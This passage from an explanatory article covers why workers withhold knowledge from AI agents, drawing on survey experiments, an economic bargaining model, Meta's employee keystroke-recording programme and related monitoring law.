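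1. Each person wrote down what they would do and explained their reasoning.
2. A language model played two coworkers, who asked what to do in the situation and why.
3. The model turned all of this into about 15 points of reusable knowledge and showed them as a preview of an agent skill. The person could correct or delete any of them.
4. The person decided whether to release the material to an imagined organisation's collection and, if so, which of six categories to include. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned that AI systems would use it, and the other half that human professionals would.
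5. The person then made the same decision about a real public collection.

| What people released | To AI systems | To human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, to the organisation | 77% | 97% |
| Anything, to the public collection | 60% | 90% |
| Their written reasoning, to the public collection | 43% | 84% |
| The reasons for their decisions, as the model extracted them, to the public collection | 43% | 74% |
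| Their task output, to the public collection | 40% | 77% |

In the imagined organisation, seven of 30 people refused to let AI systems use anything, while one of 31 refused to let human professionals do so. When the release was real, the gap was wider, and people withheld their reasoning from AI systems about as often as their finished work. This is a problem for an agent whose task depends on the reasons behind a decision.

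People were also reluctant to release their conversations, about equally so for AI systems and for human professionals. Among those who released anything to the organisation, 65% included conversations for AI systems and 63% for human professionals, compared with 87% to 90% for written reasoning and task output. One participant worried about exposing private feedback on employees. Agents may miss a lot without these conversations, because follow-up questions often bring out what people omit from a written account, as they did with the surgeons.

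### Worries about control and replacement

Participants then rated the consequences they expected from sharing their knowledge, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07, against 3.10 in the human group) and more control over how others would interpret their knowledge (4.70 against 3.94). Both groups were about equally worried that somebody would use their knowledge without the necessary context.

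Five people in the AI group mentioned workers being replaced, in their own words, compared with one in the human group. One participant feared that AI "ends up replacing you because you have trained AI to replace your functions". About half the human group said the benefit to others influenced their decision, but only about a quarter of the AI group did. Some of that quarter said they were glad to contribute because they had already benefited from other people's knowledge through AI.

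Song and colleagues also asked which of seven conditions would make people more willing to share. On average, both groups rated all seven above the "no change" point. People in the AI group gave higher ratings than those in the human group to being credited when somebody reused their knowledge (6.07 against 4.97) and to keeping control of it, meaning the ability to review, correct, restrict or withdraw it (6.03 against 5.26). The groups' ratings did not differ clearly for consent for specific uses, payment, human oversight of important decisions, or protection against replacement or performance evaluation.

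Some people in the AI group wanted a notification whenever somebody used their contribution, so they could correct anything out of date. Others preferred to stay anonymous.

With only 61 participants, the estimates are rough, and the main result would have changed a lot if a few of their decisions had been different. Participants said how they would handle an invented case, so they had no real employer's secrets or customers to protect and no job at risk. Song and colleagues think paying people to take part may have made them more willing to share than they would be at work. The researchers described the recipient only as "AI systems", so it isn't clear whether people objected to training a model, to storing notes for one, or to agents acting on the notes.

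### Holding back as a rational choice

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, argues that workers who fear replacement have good reason to withhold what they know. In its survey of 1,039 employed Americans, more than 80% said they had expertise that went beyond their company's documents and training materials, in areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects. People may overrate their own expertise, but the result suggests that much of what workers know is still unrecorded.

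In one experiment, all the participants watched a video of AI doing office work, and half also learned from it that companies can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. This half were more likely to say that they would refuse extra monitoring and withhold documentation of their work. Among participants with useful information in private messages or in their own AI prompts, those who had learned about the training were 6.38% less willing to share any of it with their employer. They were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individuals' work.

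These effects are modest, and mostly reflect what people said they would do. One part of the survey came closer to a real choice, because many participants earn extra money by answering surveys. Participants who had learned about the training were less willing to let their answers train an AI that answers surveys, and wanted more money to help build one. Song and colleagues mention a 2026 version of this research that adds a field experiment and examines how career incentives affect what workers provide for AI training.

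Cullen and colleagues explain the behaviour with a mathematical model of one company and several workers over two periods. In the first period, each worker decides how much knowledge to contribute, and the company uses these contributions, *k*₁, to train an AI system. In the second period, the system can produce output worth α(*k*₁) even if a job is unfilled. Without contributions, the system is not useful, so α(0) = 0.

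The more knowledge workers contribute to an AI system, the better the company can manage without them, which weakens their position when they next negotiate their pay. Workers who understand this hold some knowledge back, which lowers output now and makes the AI system worse later. The company can't prevent this by writing full disclosure into their contracts, because it can't observe what each person knows. In some cases even the company ends up worse off than it would have been without AI, and it would gain by committing not to train on its workers' data.

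### Who should own the data

Cullen and colleagues found that 70% of the people who had learned about the training favoured a right to sell their own work data. In the model, that right removes workers' reason to withhold knowledge, but it can leave them worse off than if AI didn't exist, because what one worker knows overlaps with what others know.

Suppose data from either of two workers would make the AI system worth 8 to the company, and data from both would make it worth 10. If they negotiate separately, the company expects to get the other worker's data anyway, so each worker's data adds only 2. If the workers and the company have equal bargaining power, each worker gets 1, for a total of 2. If the workers negotiate as a group, the company would lose all 10 if they refused, so together they get 5. Selling their data separately also weakens both workers' position on wages.

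Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, which in the model makes both the company and its workers better off than they would be without AI. The model leaves out disagreements among workers, such as how to share the money between someone with rare expertise and someone with very little.

No one else knows what the payment engineer knows about the bank, so the engineer could bargain alone. But telling the company a single fact about one bank would hardly help it replace the engineer, whereas explaining how to recognise trouble at any bank might. Staff may therefore be more open about the reasons for particular decisions than about their skills, although neither study tested this.

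### Meta's collection of clicks and keystrokes

Some companies collect data on how their staff work without asking them to explain it. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Reuters first reported this, in a story that the business magazine Profit carried as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

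Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as how they choose from menus. He said the company would use the data only to train models and had safeguards for sensitive content. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct, review and improve them. Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its staff from 20 May.

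Bosworth told Meta staff that they could not opt out of tracking on their work laptops, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. More than 1,500 signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. TechCentral.ie reports that Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, acknowledged their concerns about privacy and their wish for more control.

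On 22 June, a Meta engineer warned colleagues that the databases of recorded activity were open to people across the company. Meta paused the programme while it investigated. Its spokeswoman, Tracy Clayton, said the company had "no indication at this time" of improper access, according to Outlook Business. By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned. It has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

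Recordings like these could teach an agent to use office software, and records of people correcting agents might show some of their judgment. But neither would include the engineer's phone calls to the bank, so the agent would not learn the reason for the retry limit. Staff who are upset about being recorded may also be less willing to explain such things when an agent asks.

### Monitoring and ownership in law

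Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that the United States has no federal limit on monitoring workers. She said that state laws require employers, at most, to tell workers about it in general terms. Meta could therefore start its programme there without offering anyone a choice.

European law is much stricter. A German company dismissed an employee after its keystroke recorder showed a lot of private internet use. The Federal Labour Court found that the recorder violated data protection law and the employee's constitutional rights, even though the company had told staff it would log their computer use (Global Compliance News, 2017). In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software recorded when people working from home stopped using the keyboard or mouse (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

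Both employers were checking on their staff, while Meta said it wanted examples to train models. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, nevertheless thinks European law would probably prohibit a programme like Meta's.

Under the US Copyright Act, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, so a note about the retry limit would belong to the payment company. Copyright covers the wording of the note but not the fact in it. The bank's rule might be confidential information that the engineer is not allowed to take to a competitor, but the engineer can take the general skill of diagnosing payment failures to another job. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets similarly gives employers no ground for restricting employees' use of experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work.

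These rules date from a time when employees who left a company took their skills with them. They don't settle what the company owes the engineer if an agent keeps using the engineer's skill after the engineer leaves.

### The employer's case and the worker's case

An employer can point out that it paid for the time the engineer spent dealing with the bank, and that customers will suffer if nobody passes on what happened. Companies have long expected staff to train their successors and hand over their work. Sharing can also help other staff. Cullen and colleagues cite research on customer service in which AI trained on the best workers' conversations made less skilled workers more productive.

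Workers can reply that a handover used to help one successor, while an agent can apply their methods everywhere, indefinitely, without their involvement. Many also accepted recording for a different purpose, such as checking the quality of calls. In a 2024 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 75% of American firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools. Of these, 90% did not let workers opt out. Meta's employees also objected that passwords, immigration documents and credit card details may appear on a work screen.

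The employer's case for asking staff to share what they know seems strongest for facts that colleagues and customers depend on, such as the bank's rule. It is weaker for a full copy of how somebody works, like the one COLLEAGUE.SKILL tries to produce from a person's messages and documents. An employee loses little by explaining a setting but may lose their job by helping to build a substitute for themselves, and the employer gets most of the benefit.

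### Whether credit, consent, pay or control would help

Most of the evidence on what would change people's minds comes from asking them.

| What the company offers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Credit | People in Song and colleagues' AI group said it would make them more willing. A trial in a real company is under way. |
| Consent | Song and colleagues gave everyone a choice, so they could not compare this with compulsory collection. |
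| Pay | People who knew about AI training wanted more money to help with it, in Cullen and colleagues' survey. Neither study tested whether pay improves what staff provide. |
| Continued control | People in Song and colleagues' AI group said it would make them more willing. Nobody in the study had a chance to use it. |
| Collective ownership | It works best in Cullen and colleagues' model, but they did not try it with real workers. |

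The most direct test of whether staff will share what they know is an experiment in giving them credit for it. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a large consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to create AI agents trained on their knowledge. In a randomly chosen half of about 300 teams, people can earn recognition, better chances of promotion, and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The other teams are not told about these rewards.

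The firm also tells half of the employees that it may combine similar agents. It tells the other half that it will not, so the agents of employees in that half will compete with those of their colleagues. Employees can make their decision to take part depend on how many similar colleagues also do. This option matters because withholding knowledge does not protect an employee's job if a colleague provides the same knowledge.

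Cullen and Perez-Truglia registered the trial in July 2026 and have not published results. The main measure is whether employees sign up, so a positive result would not show that they shared their best knowledge. Credit might even encourage them to share too much. Some Answer Garden experts wrote very long replies, possibly because they were concerned about their reputation.

Giving staff credit or control can conflict with what an agent needs. An agent that finds a note about the retry limit should be able to learn who wrote it in case it has a further question, but the author may want to stay anonymous. Song and colleagues suggest recording the source for audits and deciding separately who can see the name. The software could then forward the agent's question to the author without revealing their name.

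A right to withdraw contributions creates a more serious problem, because if the engineer withdrew the note on leaving, the next agent might raise the limit. A company could reasonably keep facts about its own systems while letting people withdraw descriptions of how they personally work. It would have to explain this before anyone contributed.

### Answers from reluctant staff

Staff who don't want to help an agent can withhold what they know without openly refusing. In 2012, Catherine Connelly and three other management researchers introduced the term "knowledge hiding" for deliberately withholding knowledge that another person has asked for. They distinguished three ways people do this, and each would affect the payment agent differently.

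| Form of hiding | What the engineer might reply | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive hiding: giving a wrong or partial answer, or promising one later | "I think it was to save on fees." | Compare the fees with the lost revenue and raise the limit |
| Playing dumb: pretending not to know | "I don't remember changing that." | Conclude that nobody knows the reason, and perhaps raise the limit |
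| Rationalised hiding: giving a reason for not answering | "I can't discuss that bank without permission." | Leave the limit alone and ask a manager for permission |

The third reply is much the safest, because it reveals that there is a reason. It may also be perfectly honest.

Research on knowledge hiding has mostly concerned what employees conceal from one another. This is also true of the recent studies Song and colleagues cite on how workplace AI affects knowledge hiding, so they don't directly show how often people mislead an AI system. A 2014 study by Matej Černe and others found that people who hide knowledge from colleagues provoke distrust, which makes those colleagues unwilling to share with them. An agent won't withhold knowledge in return, so staff who resent it may have less reason to be honest with it.

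A misleading answer can be worse than none. In the earlier example of Shaikh's rule for asking, the agent was 95% sure that a higher limit was harmless, and the engineer was right 99% of the time. Suppose resentment makes the engineer's answers wrong 10% of the time. If the agent's confidence is accurate and it accepts every answer, asking doubles its chance of a mistake, from 5% to 10%. It will still ask, because it still puts the engineer's accuracy at 99%.

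Pressing staff for answers may not improve the answers either. An employee who must answer dozens of agents before going home may say something plausible but wrong, as the boy did when experimenters pressed him to describe winning patterns. Each interruption makes it more tempting to do so.

An agent can check some answers. If the engineer blames processing fees, it can look in the accounts for the fees and check for other events around the date of the change, such as the bank freezing accounts. A description of how the engineer judges a complaint is harder to check, especially if it leaves out the exceptions. Companies should therefore let staff reply "I don't know" or "there is a reason, but I'd rather explain it to a person", and have agents leave the setting unchanged until somebody has followed up.
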